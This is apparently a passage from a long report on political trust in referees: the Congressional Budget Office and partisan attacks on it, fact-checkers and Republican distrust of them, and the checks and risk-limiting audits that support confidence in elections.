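In 2015 Republicans, who controlled both chambers of Congress, declined to reappoint the director, Douglas Elmendorf, despite his wide reputation for fairness. They also passed a rule requiring "dynamic scoring". A conventional estimate allows for changes in people's behaviour but assumes that the policy doesn't change the size of the economy. A dynamic estimate also counts the budget effect of any economic growth the policy causes. If a tax cut would lose $100 billion but cause enough growth to bring back $10 billion, its conventional cost is $100 billion and its dynamic cost is $90 billion.

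The Republicans had a reasonable point. If a tax cut causes growth, an estimate that ignores the growth overstates the cost of the cut. Elmendorf's defenders objected that politicians were overriding the director's professional judgement on method, which could lead to further meddling. The article in The Conversation raised the same concern but argued that the dispute over method was a distraction, because standard models show only small effects. CBO now produces dynamic estimates when Congress asks, and says that the feedback from the economy has generally been small compared with a policy's direct effects.

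Republicans did not get more favourable estimates by choosing a new director. Under Keith Hall, the economist they picked, CBO estimated in 2017 that up to 24 million people could lose insurance under the Republican health bill. According to LegBranch's *The Congressional Budget Office*, Mick Mulvaney, Trump's budget director, then said that CBO's time had "probably come and gone". Two House Republicans made proposals to cut its funding and staff by as much as half. All eight former directors, from both parties, wrote to congressional leaders defending CBO, according to CBPP, a left-leaning think tank. The House voted both proposals down.

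Democrats have also disputed CBO's estimates, including those for the Affordable Care Act and President Biden's Build Back Better plan. In early 2021, after CBO gave an unfavourable estimate of a higher minimum wage, some Democratic Senate staffers pushed to fire its director, Swagel, and drafted a list of replacements. Their leaders refused. In 2023 Swagel got a second term on the recommendation of House Republicans and Senate Democrats.

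### The $2.4 trillion estimate

The 2025 attack was unusual because the White House led it in public. Trump called CBO "Democrat controlled". Econbrowser's *First thing we do, let’s kill all the beancounters* (2025) reports that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise described it as "a referee that tries to sack our quarterback". Swagel replied that CBO was using the methods Congress required and that he was a Republican himself.

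Part of the disagreement was about economic growth. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called CBO's assumption of 1.8% long-term growth "absurd". The assumption was fair to dispute, since nobody knows future growth, but the dispute does not suggest that CBO had treated this bill differently from others.

The baseline also mattered. CBO measures a bill against current law, under which many of the 2017 tax cuts were due to expire, so renewing them counted as a cost. Senate Republicans wanted to compare the bill with current policy instead, so that renewing the cuts would count as free. Some fellow Republicans objected, including the conservative Representative Chip Roy, who called the idea "fairy dust".

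According to RedState, the administration said the bill would reduce the deficit by $1.4 trillion, a difference of $3.8 trillion from CBO's estimate. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Leavitt as promising "$1.6 trillion in savings". If she meant spending cuts alone, the figure was not far from CBO's $1.3 trillion estimate of those cuts, but it left out the lost revenue.

Other modelling groups' estimates were much closer to CBO's. James Capretta of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compared CBO's figures with those of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the Yale Budget Lab and the Tax Foundation, which generally favours lower taxes. Econbrowser, an economics blog, reproduced the comparison and challenged readers to find a drastically different number in it. The blog's author disclosed having worked with Swagel.

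Agreement among these groups is good evidence that CBO had not slanted its estimate, particularly because some of them would have had no reason to help Democrats. It is weaker evidence that the estimate was accurate, because the groups use much of the same data and research and could all be wrong together.

### Did CBO's staff give only to Democrats?

Leavitt, the press secretary, also attacked CBO's staff. NOTUS's *Leavitt Dismisses CBO as a ‘Partisan’ Institution That Can’t Be Trusted* quotes her claim that not "a single staffer" had contributed to a Republican since 2000, while many had given to Democrats in every election cycle.

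Taken literally, the first half is false. *'Completely made up'*, an article on the left-leaning site Raw Story, reports that the campaign finance database OpenSecrets shows a 2014 donation by Swagel to a Republican candidate. But Swagel didn't join CBO until 2019, so the narrower claim that nobody had given to a Republican while working at CBO could still be true.

The second half has some support. Fox News found that the head of CBO's health analysis division gave $300 to John Kerry's presidential campaign in 2004, and that another analyst had given to Biden and several Democratic members of Congress. Freking says staff may not donate to members of Congress. A gift someone made before joining the office would not break this rule.

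Voter registration is a better guide to a whole staff's politics than campaign donations, because few people donate. The Foundation for Government Accountability, a right-leaning think tank, counted 78.9% Democrats, 12.5% Republicans and 8.6% independents at the CBO, with more than 93% Democrats in the health division. The Daily Caller News Foundation quotes Hayden Dublois, who co-wrote the think tank's report, as concluding that "CBO is biased".

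The imbalance is therefore real, but it does not show that anyone changed an estimate. Joyce, quoted by Econbrowser, calls the accusation an insult to committed professionals and says that being nonpartisan means keeping politics out of the work. This is a fair answer to the charge of deliberate bias, but it is less convincing about unintentional bias, since colleagues who share a political outlook may fail to question the same assumptions. The imbalance is a problem even if every estimate is sound, because CBO's own standard includes being perceived as free from bias. The ChatGPT experiment showed how much a few true facts about donations can weaken a source.

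Republicans would still have this problem if they switched to another forecaster. The Washington Free Beacon's *Yale's 'Nonpartisan' Budget Lab Was Founded By Biden Officials* makes the same charge against one of the groups in Capretta's comparison. The Free Beacon counted 337 donations, worth $102,675, from the lab's staff and board members to liberal candidates or causes, and effectively none to Republicans.

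### Use in Congress, trust among voters

Legislators can use a number without trusting its source. The Washington Post's fact-checker Glenn Kessler, quoted on the blog News From ME, noted that House Speaker Mike Johnson had cited CBO a few days before he attacked it in an interview. Kessler said members of both parties do this.

They also need the office to deal with each other. Washington Monthly argued in 2025 that a White House loyalist at CBO would have discredited the Republicans' own figures. Republicans who cared about the deficit wanted a credible estimate before they voted, and some might have abandoned the bill without one. CBO can also be convenient to blame. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who ran it from 2003 to 2005, told Michigan Public's *What's the CBO* that Congress "gets to hide behind you and they get to vent at you".

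None of this requires voters to believe the estimates, and many seem not to. *Does the public believe in government statistics* (Frankovic, 2017) found little change in opinions of the Republican health bill after CBO published its figure of 24 million. In July 2025, about a month after the $2.4 trillion estimate, YouGov found that 80% of Democrats but only 22% of Republicans expected Trump's budget to increase the deficit. Some Republicans may never have heard of the estimate, and others may have expected economic growth to make up the difference.

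Broader polls suggest that trust in official numbers depends heavily on who is president. In early 2026, YouGov found that 67% of Republicans and 22% of Democrats trusted federal economic data. The Democratic figure had been 54% a year earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that in a September 2026 survey by the AP-NORC Center (2026) and USAFacts, 61% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans had low trust in federal information about the budget. These questions covered the federal government in general, so they don't measure how much either party trusts CBO, though people who can't tell it apart from the president's agencies may judge them all together.

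CBO's position therefore seems to depend much more on its usefulness to legislators than on public trust. An AI evaluator whose reports had no formal role in any decision would lack this protection, so politicians could ignore a finding they disliked.

### Who defends the referee?

Joyce argues that CBO also needs defenders inside Congress. In the passage quoted by Econbrowser, he says that presidents' staffs have often attacked the office and that the Budget Committees have generally defended it. In 2025 the committees mostly did not, and Jodey Arrington, the Republican chairman of the House Budget Committee, was one of the critics. Joyce thinks the committees' silence is more dangerous than White House hostility, because a weaker CBO means a weaker Congress. In testimony summarised in the University of Maryland's *Modernizing the Congressional Support Agencies*, he told legislators that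 the office would be of limited use to anyone if people came to see it as "one more source of partisan noise".

Some Republicans say they want to reform the office rather than weaken it. The Daily Signal's *How a ‘Nonpartisan’ Government Budget Office May Be Misleading Lawmakers on Spending* describes a bill that would make CBO share its models and assumptions with Congress. CBO already publishes some of its data and computer code, so the bill would extend an existing practice.

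In November 2026 a dispute began over who would lead the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a sister agency of the Congressional Budget Office that audits federal spending for Congress. The president nominates the GAO's head for a 15-year term. *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader* (Heckman, 2026) reports that members of Congress got 24 hours to find candidates, and that leading Democrats called the process a "sham". The previous search took more than a year. Trump then nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the Office of Management and Budget.

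*Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that GAO has repeatedly found that the administration broke the law on withholding funds, and that GAO's head can sue over it. If the Senate confirms Ueland, who comes from the office accused of breaking the law, he will decide whether to sue. *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Republicans are about to lose control of Congress and that Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has promised a "bipartisan process" under a Democratic majority.

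The president has no such role at CBO, but the office will face a similar test when Swagel's second term ends in 2027. Democrats will then be able to choose his successor without Republican agreement, as Republicans could in 2015.

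## Why do Republicans trust fact-checkers less than Democrats do?

Fact-checkers publish verdicts on whether politicians' statements and popular online claims are true. Politicians don't need fact-checkers the way Congress needs somebody to estimate what bills will cost, so a party that dislikes a verdict has little reason to defend whoever issued it. In the United States, most of the distrust comes from Republicans, and people have long argued about whether fact-checkers deserve it.

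### The code of principles

Fact-checkers have tried to earn trust from all sides by signing a written code. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) runs the code and decides who may display its badge. The IFCN is part of the Poynter Institute, a nonprofit that trains journalists and owns PolitiFact, one of the best-known American fact-checkers.

The International Fact-Checking Network's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* lists five principles, which break down into 31 criteria. Signatories promise to:

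- judge equivalent claims by the same standard, whoever made them, and take no position on policy;
- give their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check;
- name every funder that provides 5% or more of their revenue, and say who has editorial control;
- explain how they choose, research and write their checks;
- correct mistakes openly.

An organisation cannot join if a government, party or politician controls its editorial work. It can take government money, though, if the assessor finds a clear separation between the funder and the editors.

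According to the International Fact-Checking Network's *Application process for the IFCN code of principles*, an applicant pays $200 towards the cost of an outside assessor, who knows journalism in the applicant's region and receives $350 from the network. The assessor checks the application against the criteria, may ask for changes, and recommends approval or rejection. Approval requires at least six favourable votes on the network's advisory board. Signatories have to reapply every year, and the board can remove one that breaks the code in between. The requirements for renewal are basically the same as for new applicants, according to the network's *IFCN's Code of Principles Transparency Report for 2020*.

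This is more scrutiny than most news organisations accept, but much of it comes from other fact-checkers. The board members who vote on applications work for fact-checking organisations, though they don't vote on their own organisation's application. The board also has independent members, but they don't vote on applications, according to the International Fact-Checking Network's transparency statement. Someone who thinks fact-checkers as a group lean left will not be reassured that they certify each other.

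The code is also vague about which claims to check. A signatory must not "unduly concentrate" on one side and should consider a claim's reach and importance, but the code gives no numbers, and it would be hard to write any. Suppose, for example, that politicians in each of two parties make 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and a fact-checker looks harder for falsehoods in party A.

| | Party A | Party B |
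|---|---|---|
| False claims made | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| False claims checked | 40 | 10 |
| True claims checked | 10 | 10 |
| Share of checked claims rated false | 80% | 50% |

All 70 verdicts are correct, so an assessor who read every check would find no errors, but the totals still make party A look much less honest. Requiring equal numbers of checks for each party wouldn't solve this problem, because one party's politicians may really say more false things or hold more powerful offices. An AI evaluator can mostly avoid the problem by giving every developer's model the same tasks, though it still has to choose the tasks.

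### How wide is the gap?

The most widely quoted figures come from a Pew survey in early 2019, in which 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said that fact-checking efforts by news outlets and other organisations "tend to favor one side" rather than "tend to deal fairly with all sides" (Walker and Gottfried, 2019, *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor*).

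Later polls asked about related subjects. Roll Call's *Republicans dislike social media fact-checking, Democrats welcome it, survey says* (2020) reports a Pew question about social media companies labelling elected officials' posts as inaccurate or misleading. Boston University's *Across parties, Americans accept removal of false health info* (2025) covers a January 2025 poll about unverified health claims. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) has the newest figures, which concern the news media in general and come from a summer survey of 1,036 adults.

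| Poll | Respondents' view | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2019 | Fact-checkers "tend to deal fairly with all sides" | 69% | 28% | 41 points |
| Pew, 2020 | Approve of labelling officials' posts | 73% | At most 29% | At least 44 points |
| Boston University, 2025 | "Acceptable" for platforms to rely on independent fact-checkers | 73% | 55% | 18 points |
| AP-NORC, 2026 | Media reporting is always or often based on facts | 30% | 11% | 19 points |

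The questions are about different things, so the results don't show that the gap has halved. The first is about bias. The third is about whether platforms may use fact-checkers for health claims, which a person could accept while thinking fact-checkers are biased. The last doesn't mention fact-checkers, and its gap is smaller partly because few Democrats trust the media either.

Two other polls from January 2025 show how much the wording matters. Both were taken after Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would stop using fact-checkers in the United States. Issues & Insights (2025), a conservative opinion site, asked whether the change was a victory for free speech, and a plurality said yes. David Rand and Cameron Martel, two MIT researchers, asked nearly 1,000 people about putting "false information" labels on posts that independent fact-checkers had judged false. In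 The Hill's *We need content moderation*, they report that 83% of respondents and 63% of Republicans supported the labels. Only 11% of Republicans wanted platforms to rely on users alone.

Many Republicans therefore seem to think that fact-checkers are biased but still want platforms to use them. These views are compatible, because people may prefer a biased fact-checker to none.

### Do fact-checkers pick on Republicans?

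Conservative critics have counted how often fact-checkers check each party and what ratings they give. NewsBusters' *Zero Lies! So Far in 2026, PolitiFact Implies the Democrats NEVER Mangle* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of the year, PolitiFact rated Republican elected and appointed officials "Mostly False" or worse in 22 of 32 checks, and Democratic ones in none of 11. After the State of the Union address, NewsBusters' *123 to 4* (2026) counted 123 checks by national media on President Trump and four on Abigail Spanberger, who gave the Democratic reply.

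The second count is weak evidence of bias because Trump spoke for much longer, as NewsBusters concedes, and a president's claims matter more than a governor's. The first count is harder to dismiss, since a difference as large as 22 of 32 against none of 11 is very unlikely to be chance. But PolitiFact could get that result either by choosing claims unfairly or by choosing them fairly while Republicans made more false ones. To find out which, somebody would have to draw a random sample of each party's checkable claims and have people from both parties rate them.

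The closest thing to such a test covers social media users, who are not the people PolitiFact mostly rates. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election. They argue that if one side shares more misinformation, even an unbiased policy will penalise that side more often. The argument is logically sound, but a sceptic will ask who decided what counted as misinformation.

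Republicans' posts on X (formerly Twitter) receive more corrections than Democrats' posts, even under a system that displays a correction only if users who normally disagree rate it helpful. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined 281,382 English-language notes from this system, Community Notes, in which users write the corrections. The notes dated from January 2023 to June 2024. According to a summary in Indicator, a publication about online deception, Republicans' posts received about 60% of the proposed notes and 70% of the notes rated helpful. Users rated 10.4% of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts as helpful, compared with 6.8% for Democrats' posts.

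Users proposed more notes on Republicans' posts than on Democrats', even though Democrats posted more over the period. This might be because more Democrats volunteer to write notes, but that would not easily explain why the notes on Republicans also did better in a vote that requires agreement across the political divide.

The study has limits. The researchers used a language model to help infer each user's party from the accounts that person followed, and they may have included some people outside the United States. They also did not measure how often elected officials mislead people. Still, the study makes an unequal count hard to treat as proof of bias, since a system without professional fact-checkers also produced one.

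### Journalists' politics and politicians' attacks

Most fact-checkers are journalists, and few American journalists are Republicans. In a 2022 Syracuse University survey, 36% of journalists called themselves Democrats, 3% Republicans, and about half independents. Fact-checkers are a small part of the profession and could differ from it, but a Republican could reasonably assume their politics are similar.

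Some of Republicans' distrust of fact-checkers seems to be distrust of journalism. In Pew's 2019 survey, 89% of Republicans said news organisations favoured one side, a larger share than said the same of fact-checkers. In AP-NORC's 2026 survey, 39% of adults were very likely to consider information factual if it came from a nonpartisan source, but only 17% if the media had verified it.

MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024), a summary of research by Martel and Rand, reports that Republicans were less likely than Democrats to trust fact-checking organisations, whether these leaned left or right. This suggests that staff politics don't fully explain the gap in trust. Hiring more conservatives might improve the work, but it probably wouldn't be enough to close the gap.

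Steve Hayes, who edits the conservative site The Dispatch and ran fact-checks there, blames some of the profession's habits. In ABC News' *No more fact-checking for Meta*, he says that fact-checkers invite scrutiny of their own work by presenting themselves as the arbiter of truth. Labels such as PolitiFact's "Pants on Fire" attracted attention but also caused resentment. Angie Drobnic Holan, the IFCN's director, replied that the accusation of bias comes from people who want to "exaggerate and lie without rebuttal or contradiction". That may be true of some politicians, but it doesn't explain why 70% of Republican voters agreed that fact-checkers are biased.

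Martel and Rand found that Republicans who knew more about how news is produced, scored higher on a reasoning test or had better web skills trusted fact-checkers even less than other Republicans did. Among Democrats, these things made no difference. Martel and Rand suggest that politically engaged Republicans may have picked up their distrust from their party. The same pattern would appear if well-informed Republicans were better at noticing real bias. A similar pattern appeared among the most knowledgeable students in the Beirut news experiment.

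Surveys like these cannot separate the two explanations, because Republican politicians had been attacking fact-checkers for years before the surveys. Martel and Rand also tested how people behave when they see a fact-checker's verdict, which is more revealing.

### The power that Meta added

Until 2016 a fact-check was mainly an article that people could ignore. Meta then began to use verdicts from IFCN-certified fact-checkers, whom it paid. When they judged a post inaccurate, Facebook and Instagram added a warning label and showed the post to fewer people.

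On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with notes written by users. Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had "destroyed more trust than they have created", and that the recent elections felt like a "cultural tipping point". PolitiFact, which took part in the programme, noted that Zuckerberg had met Trump at Mar-a-Lago after the election and that the programme did not remove posts. Neil Brown, Poynter's president, said Meta had set its own tools and rules.

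Reducing a post's audience limits speech in practice, even if the post stays up. But Meta chose the penalties, and fact-checkers took much of the blame for them. In *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers. Here's how it affects PolitiFact* (Sanders, 2025), PolitiFact's editor-in-chief wrote that the "censorious" programme Meta described was not the one she knew.

These penalties probably did not cause most of the partisan gap. No comparable poll from before 2016 shows how Republicans felt when fact-checkers had no such power. By January 2025, after eight years of the programme, most Republicans in Rand and Martel's poll supported warning labels. In a separate experiment, Republicans considered fact-checkers more legitimate judges of content than ordinary users. The penalties probably mattered more to politicians and commentators, who had more to lose from a smaller audience. Stray and Sneider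 (2025), in *Meta Dropped Fact-Checking Because of Politics*, agree that Meta's motives were political but argue that the programme never achieved trust or scale.

The end of Meta's US fact-checking programme showed how much fact-checkers depended on the company. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 signatories in 71 countries. On average, they got 46.2% of their 2025 revenue from grants and 34.3% from Meta's programme, as Meta was still paying fact-checkers outside the United States. The programme's share had been 45.5% the year before. More than a third of the participants that gave details got over half of their revenue from it.

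In the same survey, 67.2% of organisations described their finances as vulnerable and 8.8% said they were in crisis. Over a third cut staff. The main causes were decisions by a few large funders rather than a loss of readers, since 62% of organisations said their audience had grown. Any AI evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer could lose its funding in the same way, however well it works.

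American fact-checking has shrunk only a little so far. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 65 projects at the end of 2024 and 61 a year later. But some prominent ones have ended or stalled. The Washington Post ended its Fact Checker column after its longtime writer, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout in July 2025. The Dispatch has updated its fact-check section only once since October 2025, although Hayes hopes to restart it. Losing that section would be significant because few fact-checkers have a conservative reputation.

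### Do labels work on people who distrust them?

*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Each person saw a politically balanced mix of true and false headlines. Some participants, chosen at random, saw warning labels like Facebook's on most of the false headlines, and the rest saw no labels. Participants rated how accurate each headline was or said whether they would share it.

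Fact-checkers' labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% on average and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were smaller, at 12.9% and 16.7%. Martel and Rand found no sign that labels backfired, even among the participants furthest to the right.

They offer several possible reasons. A label may make people think harder about a headline, or worry about looking foolish if they share it. Some people's distrust may also be mainly something they say in surveys. A label could work in either of the first two ways without anybody trusting its source, so the result doesn't prove that Republicans secretly trust fact-checkers.

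In an experiment with 216 participants, even openly partisan fact-checkers reduced belief in false claims without backfiring (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025, *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*). Fact-checkers from the opposing side were particularly good at correcting conservatives' belief in false claims that favoured liberals. This fits the earlier calculation about surprising verdicts, since a liberal source has no obvious reason to debunk a claim that favours liberals, but the sample was small.

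However, Indicator describes a 2024 experiment by Blanchar and Norris in which "disputed" tags that gave no reasons strengthened Trump supporters' belief in false claims of election fraud. Indicator also quotes a 2019 review by Walter and colleagues, which found that the effects of fact-checks on beliefs shrink towards zero as experiments become more like real life.

For *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Hegemann tried to create a realistic setting by having 1,450 Republicans use an imitation of Facebook in September 2025. Each saw 17 posts in which invented users endorsed real statements by Trump. Twelve of the statements were false or misleading and five were true. Hegemann randomly gave each post either no label or one attributed to fact-checkers, other users or AI, and recorded whether people reacted to it, shared it or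 commented on it.

The main analysis left out the 241 people who never engaged with any post. The table shows how much each label changed engagement with false posts.

| Label on a false post | 1,209 people who engaged at least once | All 1,450 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% engaged | 53.3% engaged |
| Fact-checkers | −1.0 point (could be chance) | −1.5 points |
| Other users | −2.1 points | −2.7 points |
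| AI | −2.3 points | −2.8 points |

Hegemann concludes that labels from independent fact-checkers did not influence Republicans. One reason to doubt this is that the fact-checkers' effect is statistically significant in the right-hand column, which includes everyone. That column may also be the fairer test, since some of the people otherwise left out may have ignored the posts because of the labels.

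Hegemann reports in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) that the advantage of AI over fact-checkers, a little over one point, held up in other checks, but the advantage of user-written notes did not. All the effects were small. More than half of the Republicans in the main analysis still engaged with a false post after a warning, although a comment that disagreed with the post would also count as engagement. The participants were younger than Republicans in general and included more women and graduates.

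Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users. This would fit the findings of *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), in which correct headline labels from AI fact-checkers raised trust in true news and lowered it in false news among both liberals and conservatives. But in the AP-NORC survey, only 9% of adults said they would be very likely to consider something factual because an AI had verified it, the lowest figure for any of the 12 characteristics listed. As with fact-checkers, people's stated trust is a poor predictor of what influences them.

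Warning labels on headlines are easier to heed than an AI evaluator's findings, because the reader only has to scroll past. A politician who accepts a finding that a favoured company's model is dangerous may have to change position on a bill.

### Two other referees under attack

Two American organisations that judged online information without being traditional fact-checkers met similar accusations.

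The Stanford Internet Observatory helped lead the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false claims about voting during the 2020 election and reported some of them to social media companies. House Republicans led by Jim Jordan accused the partnership of helping the government censor conservatives. The partnership did pass reports from election officials to platforms, but it could not remove anything itself. By its own count, platforms removed 13% of the links it reported and took no action on about two-thirds. Stanford defended the work as research and free speech.

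In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a case about federal officials' contacts with platforms, the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing, so it never decided whether anyone had been censored. By then the Stanford Internet Observatory had lost its director and several leading researchers. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the centre and said its child safety work would continue, but the Election Integrity Partnership announced that it would not work on the 2024 election or later ones. Axios' *America's fact fight fades* (2025) reports that the National Science Foundation has since cancelled grants for research on misinformation.

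The company NewsGuard scores news websites out of 100 on nine criteria, such as whether they correct errors and disclose who owns them. Advertisers use the scores to decide where to advertise, so a low score can cost a site money. Conservative critics allege that NewsGuard scores right-leaning sites lower, and in November 2024 Brendan Carr, Trump's choice to head the Federal Communications Commission, called NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel". NewsGuard says that its criteria are public and apolitical, that it contacts publishers before criticising them, and that some conservative sites outscore liberal ones.

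A lower average for conservative sites could be read in the same two ways as PolitiFact's ratings. The dispute has still led to government action. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from NewsGuard. It also approved a merger of two large advertising groups on condition that the new company would not steer advertising away from publishers because of their politics.

NewsGuard published its criteria, and one of its two founders, Gordon Crovitz, is a conservative former publisher of The Wall Street Journal. People recommend both features for a credible evaluator, but neither prevented the attacks on NewsGuard, which grew as its scores began to affect other companies' income.

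## What raises or lowers trust in election administrators?

NewsGuard's critics could read its criteria but had no part in applying them. Both parties help run American elections, yet supporters of the losing side still often doubt the result.

### Who runs elections, and who checks them

States set most of the rules, and thousands of county, city and town offices run the voting. A local clerk or election board typically keeps the voter list, hires the poll workers and oversees the count. According to the political science site Good Authority, a substantial number of states elect these officials as partisans, though many do not.

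The details vary by state, but most places have some version of these checks:

- Poll workers from both parties staff the polling places, and often handle ballots in pairs, one from each party.
- Parties and candidates appoint observers, who can watch the voting and counting and report problems but can't touch the ballots.
- Before the election, officials run marked test ballots with known totals through the counting machines, usually in public.
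- After the election, a canvassing board compares the number of ballots with the number of people who voted, looks into any discrepancies and certifies the totals. Both parties often have seats on it, though an evenly split board can deadlock.
- Officials in most states also compare a sample of paper ballots with the machine count.

These checks use the parties' distrust of each other, since each party's observers have every reason to report cheating by the other. A researcher interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *Can we improve trust in elections if the losers don't concede* thinks people find it persuasive that "either side could raise their hand" if they saw fraud.

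The checks still depend on officials doing their jobs. Butler and Harden (2024) report in *Can Institutional Reform Protect Election Certification?* that a few state-level officials took action against the results after the 2020 election. They argue that nonpartisan certification would protect the process from this kind of political pressure.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

A risk-limiting audit checks ballots until there is strong enough evidence that the reported winner won. Before it starts, officials set the risk limit, which is the largest chance they will accept of confirming the wrong winner. Checking a fixed share of ballots, such as 1%, is more work than necessary in a landslide and may be too little in a close race.

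Suppose machines have counted 100,000 paper ballots and reported 60% for Adams and 40% for Baker, and the risk limit is 5%. Officials draw one ballot at random, read it by eye, return it and draw again. They keep a score that starts at 1. Each ballot for Adams multiplies the score by 1.2, which is the reported 60% divided by the 50% that a tie would give. Each ballot for Baker multiplies it by 0.8, or 40% divided by 50%. After *a* ballots for Adams and *b* for Baker, the score is:

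*S* = 1.2^*a* × 0.8^*b*

The officials confirm the result when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit.

| Ballots drawn | For Adams | For Baker | Score | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 0.99 | Keep drawing |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 7.5 | Keep drawing |
| 150 | 90 | 60 | 20.5 | Confirm that Adams won |

To see why this limits the risk, suppose the machines were wrong and the race was really a tie. Each ballot drawn is then equally likely to be for either candidate, so on average it multiplies the score by (1.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 1. If Baker really won, the average is below 1. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the score stays below 20, officials eventually count every ballot by hand, and that count decides the winner.

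The number of ballots an audit like this must check depends mainly on the margin. It averages about 150 if a reported 60–40 result is correct, and about 15,000 if a reported 51–49 result is correct. The audit only checks whether the machines found the right winner. It can't show whether the voters were eligible, and it is worthless if somebody has tampered with the paper ballots.

Audits can catch errors, but one survey suggests that voters give them low priority. In *The Cost of Electoral Confidence*, Loffredo, Flores and Stewart (2023) asked American voters to rank six areas where election officials could put extra time and money. Voters ranked "post-election audits and recounts" last more often than any other area, at 33.9%. Republicans were more interested in checking the count, with 37.2% putting either audits or voting machines first, compared with 15.2% of Democrats. Some voters may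 have ranked audits low because they think officials already do enough of them, so the ranking doesn't prove that audits have no effect on trust.

### The winner effect

Supporters of the winning side usually become more confident in an election once they know the result, and supporters of the losing side become less confident. This winner effect was very large in 2020. Confidence in the national vote count rose from 61% to 88% among Trump's opponents after that election and fell from 56% to 28% among his supporters, according to *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025).

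Republicans regained their confidence when Trump won. NPR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026) reports that 22% of Republicans had confidence in the national count in 2020 and more than 80% had confidence in the process in 2024. After the 2026 midterms, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress, 52% trusted the count. The 2020 and 2026 figures come from different universities' polls, but differences in method are unlikely to explain swings this large. Changes in how officials ran the elections are also unlikely to explain them. Many more people voted by mail in 2020, but the quality of the count can't have improved and worsened nearly this much.

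Thad Kousser, who co-directs an election research centre at the University of California San Diego, told NPR that these polls are like asking people after an overtime basketball game whether they trust the referees. Kousser thinks trust would ideally move by about 10 points in either direction.

The most direct evidence for 2026 comes from the States United Democracy Center's *Survey*, which questioned the same 1,222 Americans just before and just after the midterms. The share of Democrats who were completely or fairly confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56% to 73%, while the share of Republicans who were only slightly or not at all confident rose from 34% to 39%. States United, which campaigns to protect elections, had found a similar rise in Republicans' confidence after Trump's 2024 victory.

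Republicans lost much less confidence during those weeks than Trump's supporters did in 2020. One possible reason is that Trump said on election night that he would accept the results, though he was questioning their honesty within days. Another is that he wasn't on the ballot.

Confidence can also change long before anyone votes. The Pew Research Center's *How confident are Americans in the midterm elections' fairness and accuracy* (2026) compares how many people in each party expected the midterms to be fair and accurate.

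| Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 77% | 47% | +30 |
| July 2026 | 58% | 55% | +3 |

The gap in confidence between Democrats and Republicans almost disappeared, but mostly because Democrats had lost confidence. The share of registered Democrats who were confident that votes would be counted accurately fell from 75% in 2022 to 55% in October 2026 (Swenson and Sanders, 2026, *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but still exceeds Republicans'*). Many Democrats were worried that the Trump administration would interfere at polling places. The administration did not interfere, and Democrats' confidence recovered when they won.

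Politicians can increase distrust in elections by claiming fraud. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) cites a survey taken after the 2020 election, in which 64% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats lacked confidence in the election's integrity. The paper notes that researchers have largely attributed this gap to repeated fraud claims by Trump and his allies, and that other research found such claims reduce trust. The Republican loss alone would probably not have produced a gap this wide.

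### Local and national counts

People trust how elections are run in their own community more than how they are run nationwide. In a Pew survey described by Van Green (2026) in *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*, 94% of the 7,692 people who said they had voted in the midterms thought officials had run the election well in their own community, and 83% thought so about the country as a whole. The table gives party figures from *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide* (2026), a local news report on the same survey.

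| Voters' opinion | Voted for a Democrat for the House | Voted for a Republican for the House | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident in the count of their own ballot | 98% | 81% | 17 points |
| Confident in the national count of polling-place ballots | 97% | 76% | 21 points |
| Officials ran the midterms well nationwide | 97% | 63% | 34 points |
| Confident in the national count of mail ballots | 94% | 44% | 50 points |

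Mail ballots account for the widest gap, but 91% of people who voted by mail were confident in the count of their own ballot, about the same share as among in-person voters. This is partly because people who distrust voting by mail tend to avoid it, but it still suggests that much of the distrust concerns ballots cast by strangers in other places.

Losing doesn't fully explain this distrust either. After the 2022 midterms, in which Republicans narrowly won the House, 41% of Republican voters were confident in the count of mail ballots, slightly fewer than in 2026.

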